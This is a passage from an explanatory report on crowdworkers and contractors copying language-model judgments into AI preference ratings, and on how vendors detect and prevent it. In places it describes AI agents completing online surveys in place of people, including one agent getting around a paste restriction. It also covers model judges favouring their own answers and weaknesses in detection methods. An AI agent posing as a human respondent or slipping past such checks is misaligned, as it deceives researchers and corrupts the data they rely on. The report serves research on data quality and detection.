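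Both survey figures look low compared with the chat histories. About 63% of respondents used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68% of them had ever used it for a study, as in the group that shared its histories, at least 43% of all respondents should have said yes. That group may have completed more studies, and some respondents may have forgotten occasionally asking a chatbot a question or not counted it as help.

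The difference between 1% of submissions and a third of the summaries in 2023 is easier to explain, because Sehgal and colleagues covered more than 127,000 studies of all kinds, while the earlier researchers chose one task that workers would be tempted to do with a language model. Workers also used ChatGPT more often in longer and better-paid studies. Preference rating can require a person to read two long answers and check their facts, so workers may be more tempted to use a language model for it than for the average study. Use did not detectably rise over the three years.

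### Written answers and clicks

Most of these methods cannot detect a copied preference label. A classifier can learn the style of a generated summary, and a worker usually has to paste the summary in. A click on A or B looks the same whether the rater read both responses or asked a chatbot. For this reason, methods that rely on text do not suit multiple-choice labeling, as Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*.

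The chat histories avoid this problem because they show what the worker asked. ChatGPT supplied a choice, rating or other exact answer in 52.6% of the assisted submissions, and an attitude, preference, evaluation or other personal answer in 55.1%. Some workers therefore ask a language model for judgments as well as prose. But the exact answers also include dates, names and calculations, and Sehgal and colleagues give no separate rate for studies in which people compare AI responses. The 0.52% in the table is a share of all submissions, including any from tasks that didn't ask for choices.

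Xu and Malkin's survey suggests that people who use a chatbot for written answers may not use it for multiple-choice questions. One multiple-choice question tested whether participants had understood an explanation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly when the researchers tried them, but only 67.4% of the participants suspected of using AI did, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin think some participants had a chatbot write their text and then clicked through the other questions without much attention. However, 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, so the difference may have more to do with that platform than with AI use.

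Raters also have less reason to use a chatbot to choose between two responses than to write a paragraph. They have to give it the prompt and both responses and wait for its answer, while guessing takes a second. For a rater who only wants to save time, using a chatbot to choose makes sense if a guess is likely to fail a check. Vendors that add golden questions or reviews may therefore lead some raters to use a chatbot instead of guessing.

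Many rating tasks, including Project Lily's, also require writing. A rater who has already pasted everything into a chatbot to produce a critique can get the rating with no extra work, and a rating that matches the critique will look more convincing. Raters may therefore copy a chatbot's ratings more often in tasks that ask for a written explanation than in those that need only a click.

The journal version of *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025) predicted that workers would soon use language models for multiple-choice questions and image tasks, if they weren't already. The chat histories confirm that some do, but they don't show how common this is among people who rate AI responses for a living.

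### AI agents that take surveys alone

An AI agent can also complete a whole survey without a person reading the questions. *An AI threat to online survey research?* (DC Sociological Society, 2025) describes how Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built one that could produce convincing survey data. Westwood showed that such agents were possible but did not measure how many were in use.

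Two studies from 2026 tried to measure this and reached different results. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) covered 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. Its automated test flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged respondents mostly gave poor answers, which is typical of the simple scripts people have used to fill in surveys for decades. Current chatbots given the survey did better than people on nearly all measures.

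Prolific funded that study, employs its lead author and built the detection tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the tool caught all 125 surveys that AI completed in a trial and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people completed. Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate on the study. He objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outside researchers cannot examine the tool.

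*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives much higher figures. Across seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests. Among people the researchers tested in person, 2.4% failed. If human participants online failed equally often and the tests caught every agent, agents would make up about 4% to 40% of participants. The true figures would be lower if people at home fail more often because they are more distracted than people under observation.

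The choice of platform made a large difference in both studies. Neither covered vendors, whose raters may work on the same project for weeks.

### What researchers and contractors have noticed

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. One hundred of them had paid crowdworkers for free-text answers, and 44 of those 100 researchers had noticed answers that appeared to come from a language model. Among researchers with more than five years of experience, 60% had noticed such answers.

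This does not mean that 44% of crowdworkers use language models, because a researcher who noticed one suspicious answer among a thousand counts the same as one who noticed 500. If a model had written 1% of answers, a researcher who collected 200 would have an 87% chance of receiving at least one model-written answer. Velutharambath and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers worried about the problem were more likely to take part in the survey.

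The 44 researchers may also have been wrong about some answers. Their most common clues were writing that resembled AI and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 researchers. A worker can write blandly or quickly without AI, and a careful user can disguise a model's style. Only nine researchers said workers had told them about using an AI tool.

There is firmer evidence that some people who train commercial chatbots use AI in their work. Cox reported in September 2026 that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor said people used it "all the time" and that it was the surest way to be removed from a project. Another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

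Two of the contractors who spoke to Cox worked for Mercor. The company told him that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes any expert it confirms has used AI for a task. Mercor has commercial reasons to stress how strictly it enforces this rule, but its statement is consistent with the contractors' accounts.

These accounts show that some of the vendors' raters use language models, but not how many. One contractor said "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, which could mean 1% or 20%. Dismissals leave out raters who weren't caught and may include some whom reviewers wrongly suspected. Cox's sources also didn't say how often the contractors had used AI for ratings rather than written comments.

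### Why workers use language models

The contractor who lost their job told Cox, "I just needed a little boost." They had felt no joy in the work and did not think it contributed to society. The Prolific participants in Zhang, Xu and Alvero's survey most often said they used AI because they needed help expressing their thoughts. Many also turned to it when they found the instructions unclear, according to Zulkey. Those who never used it tended to say that using it would be cheating or would harm the research.

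Money is probably another reason, though the evidence that AI saves workers time is mixed. In the 2023 prevention experiment, workers who admitted using a language model finished their summaries in 22% less time than the others. On a piece rate, that would raise hourly earnings by 28%. In Xu and Malkin's survey, however, suspected users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. Some workers may use AI to make a task less tiring, even if it doesn't save time.

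Workers who use ChatGPT more in general also seem more likely to use it for paid work. The 2023 experiment found this pattern, as well as more use among younger workers, and the chat histories show the same pattern for paid studies. If the relationship holds, use in paid work could rise as chatbots become more common, but the chat histories show no rise up to February 2026.

Some workers use language models but still form their own judgments. Xu and Malkin cite interviews with 17 participants in online studies, who described using language models to polish their answers rather than create them. Someone might write an opinion in their first language and have a chatbot translate it, or ask the chatbot to correct their grammar. The opinion is still the worker's, even if some of the wording comes from the model. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) similarly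 distinguishes AI that changes only how people express a response from AI that affects how they arrive at it.

Researchers differ on what counts as using a language model, which makes their estimates harder to compare. Sehgal and colleagues did not count a submission if ChatGPT only edited or translated an answer the worker had already supplied. Xu and Malkin counted any AI assistance with writing because they could not tell whether the AI had edited an answer or invented it. Some vendors' rules are stricter still, and contractors who review others' work on OpenAI projects are not allowed to use AI even for grammar or translation.

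Language model use matters most for a preference label when the model chooses between the responses, as when a rater asks a chatbot which response is better and submits its answer. A rater who only has the chatbot translate a difficult passage still makes the judgment, although the translation may hide awkward wording that a fluent reader would have marked down.

Checking facts with a language model falls somewhere between rating unaided and copying a model's rating. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models, openly let its annotators consult search engines and leading language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, while they judged pairs of responses. Its strict guidelines for this varied with the type of task and how objective or controversial it was. Language models also checked pairs with objective answers in advance, though the annotators generally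 still read the responses. The resulting labels were not copied ratings, since the developer knew about the assistance and the annotators were supposed to make the decision themselves. But if an annotator accepts a model's mistaken claim about which response is accurate, the label will reflect that mistake.

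## Can ratings made by language models be detected or prevented?

Asking workers not to use a language model, and making it harder to use one, cut estimated use by about 40% in a July 2023 experiment. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 720 Prolific workers summarize medical abstracts, and randomly assigned them to nine groups that combined three kinds of request with three obstacles (*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*).

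A third of the workers were not asked to avoid AI. Another third were asked indirectly, through an instruction to summarize the abstract "in your own words". The rest were told directly not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and warned that the researchers would monitor this. Within each third, some workers could copy and paste freely, some saw the abstract as an image whose text they could not copy, and some could not copy or paste on the page. The table shows the share of summaries that came from a language model, according to the researchers' classifier.

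| Request | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The direct request worked best when combined with an obstacle. The indirect request had no clear effect. Each group had only about 80 workers, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. The classifier may have mistaken some human summaries for machine-written ones, in which case fewer than 16% of workers used a language model despite both the direct request and the obstacle.

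Prevention also had drawbacks. Disabling paste removes one of the best clues that someone has used a model. The direct request also seemed to lower the quality of human work. Among summaries that the classifier labeled as human, those written after a direct request kept 6.2% fewer of the abstract's key terms. Workers may have tried less hard. But the classifier probably missed some model-written summaries among those produced without the request. Model-written summaries kept more key terms, so if the request reduced their number, the average would fall even if nobody wrote worse.

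Xu and Malkin tried similar measures in their 2025 survey about drones. On Prolific, they asked 50 people to agree not to use AI. None showed signs of using it, compared with four of 50 in the ordinary survey, but the difference could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting for 51 people and estimated that at least 27.5% still used a model. They had flagged 83.7% without the restriction, but they had to use a different method this time because there were no paste records. About 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Another 14% sent no keystroke data, which suggests that they had switched off the script that blocked pasting.

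### What has changed since 2023

Showing text as an image worked in 2023 because most people had to copy text into a chatbot. Chatbots now read images, so a rater can take a screenshot of a prompt and two responses and ask which is better. The rater then clicks an answer instead of pasting one, so disabling paste gives a vendor little protection against copied preference labels.

Raters can also use AI agents to get around such obstacles. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity in 270 attempts at their survey. Google's Gemini agent never completed it. Disabling paste stopped Perplexity's agent every time, but Anthropic's Claude agent entered text without pasting and finished 18 of 30 attempts.

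A plain request was more effective against Claude. When the survey asked for answers without AI, Claude declined all 30 times, while Perplexity completed seven of 30 attempts. The agents also disclosed that they were AI in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. Telling them to avoid detection made them less likely to finish. These refusals and disclosures depend on how companies train their agents, and a determined user could write more detailed instructions or choose a different agent.

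A vendor can also set a task that people pass more often than AI agents do. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study that recruited people on Prolific, cites an experiment by Can Çelebi and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check, while AI agents passed it 17% of the time. Passing shows that a person was probably present, but that person may still ask a chatbot which response to choose.

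### Why text detectors mislead

General-purpose text detectors can estimate how much of a large group's text is machine-written reasonably well and still be wrong about many individual workers, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Veselovsky and colleagues ran the commercial detector GPTZero on the summaries from their first Prolific study, and it classified 28.5% as machine-written. Their own classifier gave 33.3%. But when they ran both on the summaries from the prevention experiment, the two tools gave different results for one summary in seven.

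Detectors perform much worse after someone paraphrases a model's text, according to research that Velutharambath and colleagues review. Text that a person and a model wrote together is even harder to classify. Velutharambath and colleagues also surveyed researchers, and only five of the 44 who had noticed model-written answers used an automated detector.

On OpenAI projects, contractors who review other contractors' work must not use GPTZero or similar AI detectors because "they are not reliable", according to an internal document that Cox obtained. The document tells reviewers to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They look for repeated words, very fast work and punctuation typical of AI, such as too many em dashes. In related Slack channels, people post examples and ask whether AI wrote them. One contractor told Cox that the answer is usually yes.

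The advice about patterns makes statistical sense. Suppose 5% of critiques come from a model, and each of three clues appears in 60% of those critiques but only 20% of human ones. A critique with one particular clue then has a 14% chance of coming from a model. If the clues are independent and all three appear, the chance rises to 59%. But clues often occur together. Someone who writes formal, polished English may show all three without using AI, so several clues can be weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

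Questions with many possible answers can provide better clues. Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 participants suspected of using AI, 16 chose a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one other participant made such a choice. People without signs of AI use more often named a friend, a relative or a performer. A vendor could add such a question to a rating task, but it would catch only raters who also used a chatbot to answer it.

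### Workers who are wrongly accused

If few workers use AI, many of the people flagged by even an accurate detector will be innocent. Prolific offers researchers an optional check for signs of AI use in written answers. The company tells workers that the check wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine submissions, and Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* calls the checks "highly accurate". It tells researchers that 98.7% of its flags for AI-generated answers are correct.

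Whether both figures can be true depends on how many submissions involve AI. The table is based on the assumption that the check catches every submission involving AI and has a 0.6% error rate on the rest.

| Submissions made with AI, per 1,000 | Honest submissions flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 37% |
| 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 310 | 4 | 1.3% |

With that error rate, 98.7% of the check's flags would be correct only if nearly a third of submissions came from AI. Sehgal and colleagues found ChatGPT use in only 1% of submissions. The rate is probably higher in studies with written questions, so the share of wrong flags may fall between the values in the first two rows.

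When Prolific flags a response, the worker receives a warning and the researcher decides whether to pay. Prolific's *What to do with flagged responses?* distinguishes rejecting a submission, which withholds payment and damages the worker's record, from paying the worker but leaving the answer out of the analysis. Researchers may reject a submission after a high-confidence flag and a brief manual review, but not on suspicion alone. Some mixed results have innocent explanations, such as a participant's use of accessibility software.

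Workers whose submissions are rejected can ask the researcher to reconsider and then use Prolific's dispute process. Repeated flags can lead to a temporary ban from studies, which Prolific says its support staff cannot lift or shorten. The company promises human review before it puts an account on hold because of these flags.

Contractors on commercial projects seem to have less protection. OpenAI's reviewers must not tell contractors why they suspect AI, because contractors who know the clues can hide them. This rule also prevents an honest contractor from explaining a particular phrase or an unusually quick answer. Neither the guidance that Cox quotes nor Mercor's statement about removing rule-breakers mentions an appeal.

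Researchers often act on weak evidence too. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had noticed model-written answers. Of these, 17 rejected submissions and seven withheld payment, and some of the workers affected may have done nothing wrong.

Many workers who break the rules are not caught. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 submissions in which a worker had help from ChatGPT despite an explicit ban and the researcher then had to decide whether to pay. The worker was paid in all 60 cases.

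### What a click gives away

Prolific tells researchers that its check for language model use covers only written answers. The check therefore cannot flag a preference label that a rater copied from a model. Prolific's separate check for automated bots covers every type of question, but a person who asks a chatbot for advice and clicks on the answer it suggests is not a bot.

The rater's browser may provide some evidence, such as how often the rater leaves the page. Xu and Malkin tested a rule that flagged anyone who switched tabs at least as many times as there were open-ended questions. The rule matched their other evidence for 79.9% of participants. Flagging nobody would have matched for 76.9%, because they suspected only 46 of the 199 participants of using AI. People switch tabs for many reasons, and a rater can also photograph the screen with a phone, which leaves no trace in the browser.

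Comparing a rater with the rest of the group may not reveal model use either. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replaced each human rater in a group with a language model, one at a time, and measured how much the group's agreement changed. The change was small enough for the model to count as statistically equivalent to a person when rating films, but the test could not establish equivalence for judgments of political statements. Ratings copied from a model may therefore be hardest to detect on matters of taste, where people already disagree.

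### Removing agreement that a model could produce

Zhang and colleagues developed a way to look for copied labels across many comparisons. Their method is a form of peer prediction that discounts any agreement a language model could have produced. A developer or vendor would apply it as follows:

1. Have a language model choose a response in every comparison, and sort the comparisons by its choice.
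2. For each comparison a rater judged, look up a second rater's answer. If the two answers match, add a point.
3. Pick another comparison that the second rater judged and for which the model made the same choice. If the first rater's original answer matches the second rater's answer here, subtract a point.
4. Average the points within each group of comparisons, then combine the groups according to their size.

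Step 3 removes agreement that is unrelated to the particular comparison. For example, two raters who both usually choose A will often match even when they are judging different things.

Suppose the vendor's model chooses A in a group of comparisons. Two careful raters both choose A in 60% of them, both choose B in 20% and disagree in the other 20%, so each chooses A 70% of the time. Their choices match 80% of the time on the same comparison and 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time on different comparisons. The score is 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22.

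A rater who copies the same model always chooses A in this group. A careful rater chooses A 70% of the time, so the two match 70% of the time whether they judged the same comparison or different ones, and the copier scores 0. A rater who flips a coin also scores 0, because they match half the time in both cases.

Ordinary peer prediction draws the second comparison from the whole set without sorting it first. To see the difference, suppose the model chooses A and B equally often, and careful raters agree with it equally often whether it chooses A or B.

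| Pair of raters | Score without sorting by the model's choice | Score with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Two careful raters | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| A careful rater and a copier | 0.20 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 0.50 | 0 |

Without sorting, copiers benefit from agreeing with each other. Once more than a quarter of the raters copy, a copier can expect a higher score than a careful rater. Sorting removes this advantage as long as the copiers' models make the same choices as the vendor's.

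### When the method works

Real models don't always repeat their answers, and a rater may use a different model from the vendor's. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove their main practical result under a weaker assumption. They assume that, after the vendor accounts for its own model's choices, two careful raters still have more in common than two copiers, or a copier and a careful rater, do. They also assume that the comparisons are independent and drawn from the same distribution.

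This result covers raters who judge some comparisons sincerely and copy or guess on the rest. It does not cover raters who combine their own opinion with the model's answer, for example by choosing B only when both they and the chatbot prefer B. Ruling out every such strategy requires a stronger assumption, that the vendor's model accounts for almost all of the similarity between copied answers. The researchers tested this assumption and found that it generally failed. Even when answers came from the same model, another sample from that model did not explain all of their similarity.

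They tested the method on two datasets. One contained 3,459 social media comments, each rated as hateful, offensive or toxic by five Mechanical Turk workers. The other contained 10,461 comparisons of model responses, each rated by two ordinary raters and two experts from Prolific. The second dataset makes this one of the few detection studies to use preference labels.

Nobody knew which of the original raters had cheated, so the researchers simulated cheats by replacing some people's ratings with a language model's choices, random answers, or answers that were nearly always the most common label. Up to a fifth of the raters were cheats of each type. The table shows how often a randomly chosen original rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat when GPT-4 supplied the copied answers. Random scores would produce 50%.

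| Task | Simple agreement | Ordinary peer prediction | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 66% | 84% | 85% |
| Offensive comments | 80% | 92% | 94% |
| Toxic comments | 60% | 89% | 91% |
| Preferences between responses | 65% | 70% | 85% |

The method improved only slightly on ordinary peer prediction for comments but much more for preferences. It was also more dependable. In its worst tenth of the preference trials, ordinary peer prediction scored 43% or lower, so it tended to rank cheats above real raters. The new method scored 77% or lower in its worst tenth.

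The new method's advantage depended on which model the cheats copied. When they used Microsoft's small Phi model for preferences, an older statistical method that estimates each rater's error rate reached 97%, compared with 93% for the new one. Phi's choices probably differed enough from people's to make its users stand out.

### Where the method fails

A success rate of 85% is too low to justify dismissing people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters cheat, and both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. A cutoff that caught 50 of the cheats would also flag about 64 honest raters. The true error rate might be lower, because some of the original raters may have been cheating too. Even so, a low score is better used as a reason to review someone's work than as proof that they cheated.

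The method also needs people to disagree with the model reasonably often, so comparisons with obvious answers provide little evidence of copying. If two careful raters both choose the model's answer 96% of the time, both reject it 1% of the time and disagree with each other the other 3%, their score falls from 0.22 to about 0.02. A vendor would then need about 1,500 comparisons to tell a careful rater from a copier with a 5% chance of misjudging either, up from about 90 in the original example.

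The method may also fail if most raters copy a strong model. When GPT-4 supplied both the copied preferences and the vendor's reference answers, two copiers had slightly more in common than two people did (0.256 compared with 0.225 on the researchers' scale), which violates the assumption behind the proof. A few copiers would still score poorly when compared with careful raters, but if most raters copied GPT-4, copying could earn the higher score. The other four models tested did not violate the assumption, but GPT-4 was the most capable of the five. The tests do not show how the method would perform against the much stronger models of 2026.

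A vendor that doesn't know which model raters use can repeat the calculation with several models and keep each rater's lowest score. Careful raters should score reasonably well every time, but raters who copy a model's answers should score badly when the vendor uses a similar model. The researchers tested a simple case in which copiers chose between two models and the vendor had both. If every copier used a different model, their answers would have less in common and older methods could catch them more easily.

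### Golden questions that a chatbot can pass

Golden questions are also a weak defense against raters who copy a chatbot's answers. A vendor can choose these questions by finding comparisons where a reward model predicts the answer with near certainty, and a chatbot will probably answer most of them correctly too. If it gets 95% of them right, a rater who copies it will reach a pass mark of 17 out of 20 about 98% of the time, as often as a careful person with the same accuracy. This conclusion follows from how the questions are chosen, but no published experiment has tested it with real copiers.

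Such a test may even pass copiers more often than honest raters who are tired or in a hurry, since the same pass mark stops most people who guess on 40% of the items. More questions would catch more of the guessers but not the copiers.

To catch raters who copy chatbots' answers, a vendor could look for comparisons on which a varied group of people agree but popular chatbots choose the other response. These comparisons are harder to find, and the vendor would have to replace them as chatbots change. The vendor would also need to check that the people had not made a common mistake that the chatbots avoided.

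### Identity checks, supervision and disclosed use

Identity checks establish who holds an account. Prolific uses live ID checks when people join (Denison, 2025, *How Prolific detects bots and AI in online research*). It also combines more than 50 signals to judge whether someone is dishonest, and says that using a VPN, which hides a person's location, does not lead to a ban by itself. These measures make it harder for one person to run many accounts or leave the work to a bot, but they do little to stop a verified person from copying a chatbot's choice.

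Vendors can better control language model use by watching people work. Xu and Malkin suggest locked-down browsers, like those universities use for online exams, and screen recording as a last resort. Both make copying harder, but neither stops a rater from using a phone beside the computer. A supervised office can prevent that if it keeps phones out of the room. Supervision costs more and intrudes on workers. It also limits the work to people who can travel to the site or accept the monitoring, so the resulting group may be more honest but less varied.

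One researcher surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues prefers a compromise, a small in-house group whose answers are regularly checked at random. A long working relationship also gives a vendor more evidence about each person, which could be valuable because a few workers do most of the copying. Leaving out the 5% of workers with the most assisted submissions would have reduced the rate that Sehgal and colleagues measured from 1.00% to 0.40%. However, those workers are hard to identify without access to their chat histories.

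The remaining option is to allow some uses of AI and ask raters to disclose them. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, half of the 120 researchers who answered a question about this found AI acceptable for some purposes, most often correcting grammar. Only 14 said it was never acceptable. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend giving workers examples of what is allowed, and recording which tool they used and how much they relied on it.

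A vendor collecting preference labels could let raters use a chatbot to translate a passage or check a fact but require them to choose between the responses themselves. It could then compare labels made with and without help, and ask other people to relabel a sample of the assisted comparisons. Disclosing chatbot use works better for factual comparisons than for matters of taste, where a chatbot's choice can't replace the rater's own preference even if the rater reports using one.

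Raters also have to believe that disclosure is safe. Most workers who left clear traces of ChatGPT in the 2023 experiment did not admit to using it, although Veselovsky and colleagues had promised that an admission would not affect their pay or Prolific accounts. A contractor who can lose a job for any use of AI has much more reason to hide it.

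## What is lost when a language model does the rating?

On some tasks, a rater who copies a language model's choice does the developer little harm, and the label may even be better if the rater would otherwise have guessed. Developers openly get many ratings from models. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), for example, Anthropic uses Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave, to rank responses for training. Veselovsky and colleagues call language models "remarkable data annotators" in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* and cite a 2023 study by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues in which ChatGPT outperformed crowdworkers at labeling text.

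### How closely models agree with people

Models agree with people most closely when a question has a definite answer. For *DocScope* (2026), a test of how well models understand long documents, several models judged whether 150 answers were correct. They matched the human verdict more than 96% of the time. The model judge in *EUDAIMONIA* agreed with people 86.7% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other.

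How often a model agrees with human raters also depends on which person it is compared with. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three models judged whether sources supported claims. They agreed with one annotator 90% to 95% of the time and with another 80% to 90%. The annotators mostly labeled different claims, which may explain part of the gap, but they agreed with each other on only 88% of the 49 claims they both labeled.

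Preferences are harder for a model to judge. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two language researchers chose the better of two responses or called a tie. On the comparisons where the researchers agreed, a panel of open models from 2024 matched them 57% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have matched them 42% of the time. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that people agreed about 80% of the time with a model that used GPT-5 Thinking to rank responses according to the company's written rules for its chatbots. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable because the models and questions differed.

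In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared scores from three people and five models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, on the same 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two sets of scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What they scored | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
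| Whether the answer met the task's requirements | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer contained made-up content | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

A model came close to replacing a person in judging whether the task's requirements were met, but not in judging language or made-up content. People agreed about made-up content, which seems like a factual matter, only as closely as they agreed about language. Some factual questions are evidently hard to settle in practice, and a model's answers to them may be no more reliable than its judgments of style.

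### Less variety

In the 2023 Prolific data, machine-written summaries kept 40.1% of the key terms in the medical abstracts, compared with 31.2% for human summaries. But they were also far more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of homogeneity, compared with 27.1% for human summaries. Keeping more key terms helps someone who needs one good summary, but someone who paid to learn how different people summarize a text loses much of the variation between them.

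The difference in homogeneity may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers' classifier selected summaries that resembled ChatGPT's text, so those summaries were likely to resemble each other.

Different models may also write alike. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time and found that the answers mainly formed two clusters, a large one around rivers and a smaller one around weavers. A reanalysis in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) did not find two clusters, and the paper points out that Jiang and colleagues never collected people's answers to the same prompts. It also found that changing the prompt reliably made the models' answers more varied. The Prolific data include human summaries of the same abstracts, so they are better evidence that copying reduces variety in writing, at least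 with the models of 2023.

Copying preference labels from a model also reduces variety, by hiding disagreement between raters. If 60% of people would prefer response A, the labels from a hundred raters who judge for themselves will show roughly that split. If those raters instead copy a model that always picks A, the labels will look unanimous.

Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people judge which response was better in each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended requests. Scores from language models, reward models and model judges matched the average human judgment less closely when people disagreed or thought the responses were about equally good. Part of this drop is statistical, because the average differences are small for these pairs, and an individual person's ratings would probably match them less closely too. Even so, a model's choice is a poor guide to what people prefer in the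 cases where a developer most needs to ask them.

Variety in raters' judgments matters a great deal for humor, tone or a contested moral question, because disagreement is part of what the developer needs to measure. When one response contains an arithmetic error, every careful rater should choose the other one, so variety matters little.

### Shared biases

Raters who copy the same model repeat its mistakes, so averaging their ratings doesn't cancel out those mistakes as it does random errors. They may also repeat its bias toward responses that resemble its own.

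Awuni and colleagues measured this preference in four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). A judge from each family compared responses from all four families to 194 prompts. The responses from a judge's own family came from a related model, not from the judge itself. The researchers compared different judges' choices on the same responses. Counting only how often the Qwen judge chose Qwen's responses would have been misleading, because those responses were the strongest and other judges often chose them too.

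| Responses from | Comparisons won with a judge from the same family | Comparisons won with other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Predictability may explain much of this advantage. Judges tended to favor text that they could easily predict, and on average they gave each word or word fragment in a related model's response about twice the probability they gave those in an unrelated model's. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated effect of belonging to the same family by 61%.

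More recent models also favor their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practicing American physicians. They then hid the models' names and had each model rank all eight answers to each question. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. Showing the names reduced the gap by about 0.09 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the gap was 0.53 to 0.62 places.

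Some of a model's apparent favoritism toward its own answers is ordinary error. A model that can't answer a question may also fail to recognize the right answer, so it may choose its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this in a group of mostly older models by replacing a judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. The judges chose the replacement nearly as often. Such errors accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant after correcting for them.

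A related explanation could apply to the medical rankings. If a model has a fact about a drug wrong, the same error may affect both the answer it writes and its ranking of the answers, even without any special preference for its own work. Whether the cause is that preference or a repeated error makes little difference to a developer who receives a copied rating, since the label is wrong either way.

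However, these experiments may overstate the problem for preference labels. Developers often compare two responses from the same model, so a judge's preference for its own writing gives neither an advantage. The preference for predictable text could still favor the more conventional response.

Copying from several companies' models doesn't solve the problem either, because the models share many biases. Mukherjee and colleagues had models and people choose the better of two answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. After correction for chance, the models' agreement with each other was 0.45, but their agreement with people was 0.13. A vendor whose raters copied from different chatbots could therefore mistake fairly consistent labels for good ones.

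Averaging several models' scores helped on the everyday questions. For the task's requirements, the average of two models matched people's scores slightly better than another person did. For language and made-up content, Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that no number of similar models would do as well as one person, but the gap is small. Their figures imply a correlation on language of about 0.40 for an unlimited number of models and 0.43 for one person. On made-up content, the correlations are about 0.43 for the models and 0.44 for the person. Averaging several people's scores would raise the human figures too.

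Shared biases matter for facts as well as values. If a popular chatbot gets a date wrong, every rater who relies on it may choose the response with the wrong date.

### What the developer learns

A rating copied from a language model shows which response the model chose, and the developer could have got that by querying a model directly. By Lambert's cost estimates, the developer pays over a hundred times what a model's label would have cost. The developer also doesn't know which model the rater used or how they prompted it.

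A rating copied from a language model may contain little new information about people. OpenAI told its ranking model simply to apply the company's rules, but noted that it had trained the model on human preference data, which probably affected how the model applied those rules. A rater who copies from a model like this is partly submitting the preferences of earlier raters, as shaped by the company's training.

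Copied ratings also make it harder to find out how good AI feedback is. Developers test a model judge by comparing its choices with people's. Suppose the judge agrees with people 75% of the time, but a fifth of the supposedly human labels come from the same model. If the copied labels always match the judge's choices, measured agreement will be:

0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 100% = 80%

If half of the labels are copies, the figure rises to 87.5%. The developer might then replace more raters with the model because of labels the model supplied.

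A language model's ratings are easier to correct for factual comparisons, because the developer can check a disputed fact against another source. No outside source records which of two jokes people find funnier, so the developer has to ask people again.

### Whether anyone was consulted

Some rating projects need correct answers, while others need to find out what people think. If a rater copies a language model's correct judgment that a date is wrong, nobody's opinion is lost. But suppose a developer announces that a thousand people helped decide how its chatbot should discuss abortion, when half of them submitted a language model's choices. The announcement would be misleading even if the model had predicted every person's opinion correctly, just as an accurate forecast of how someone will vote doesn't replace their vote.

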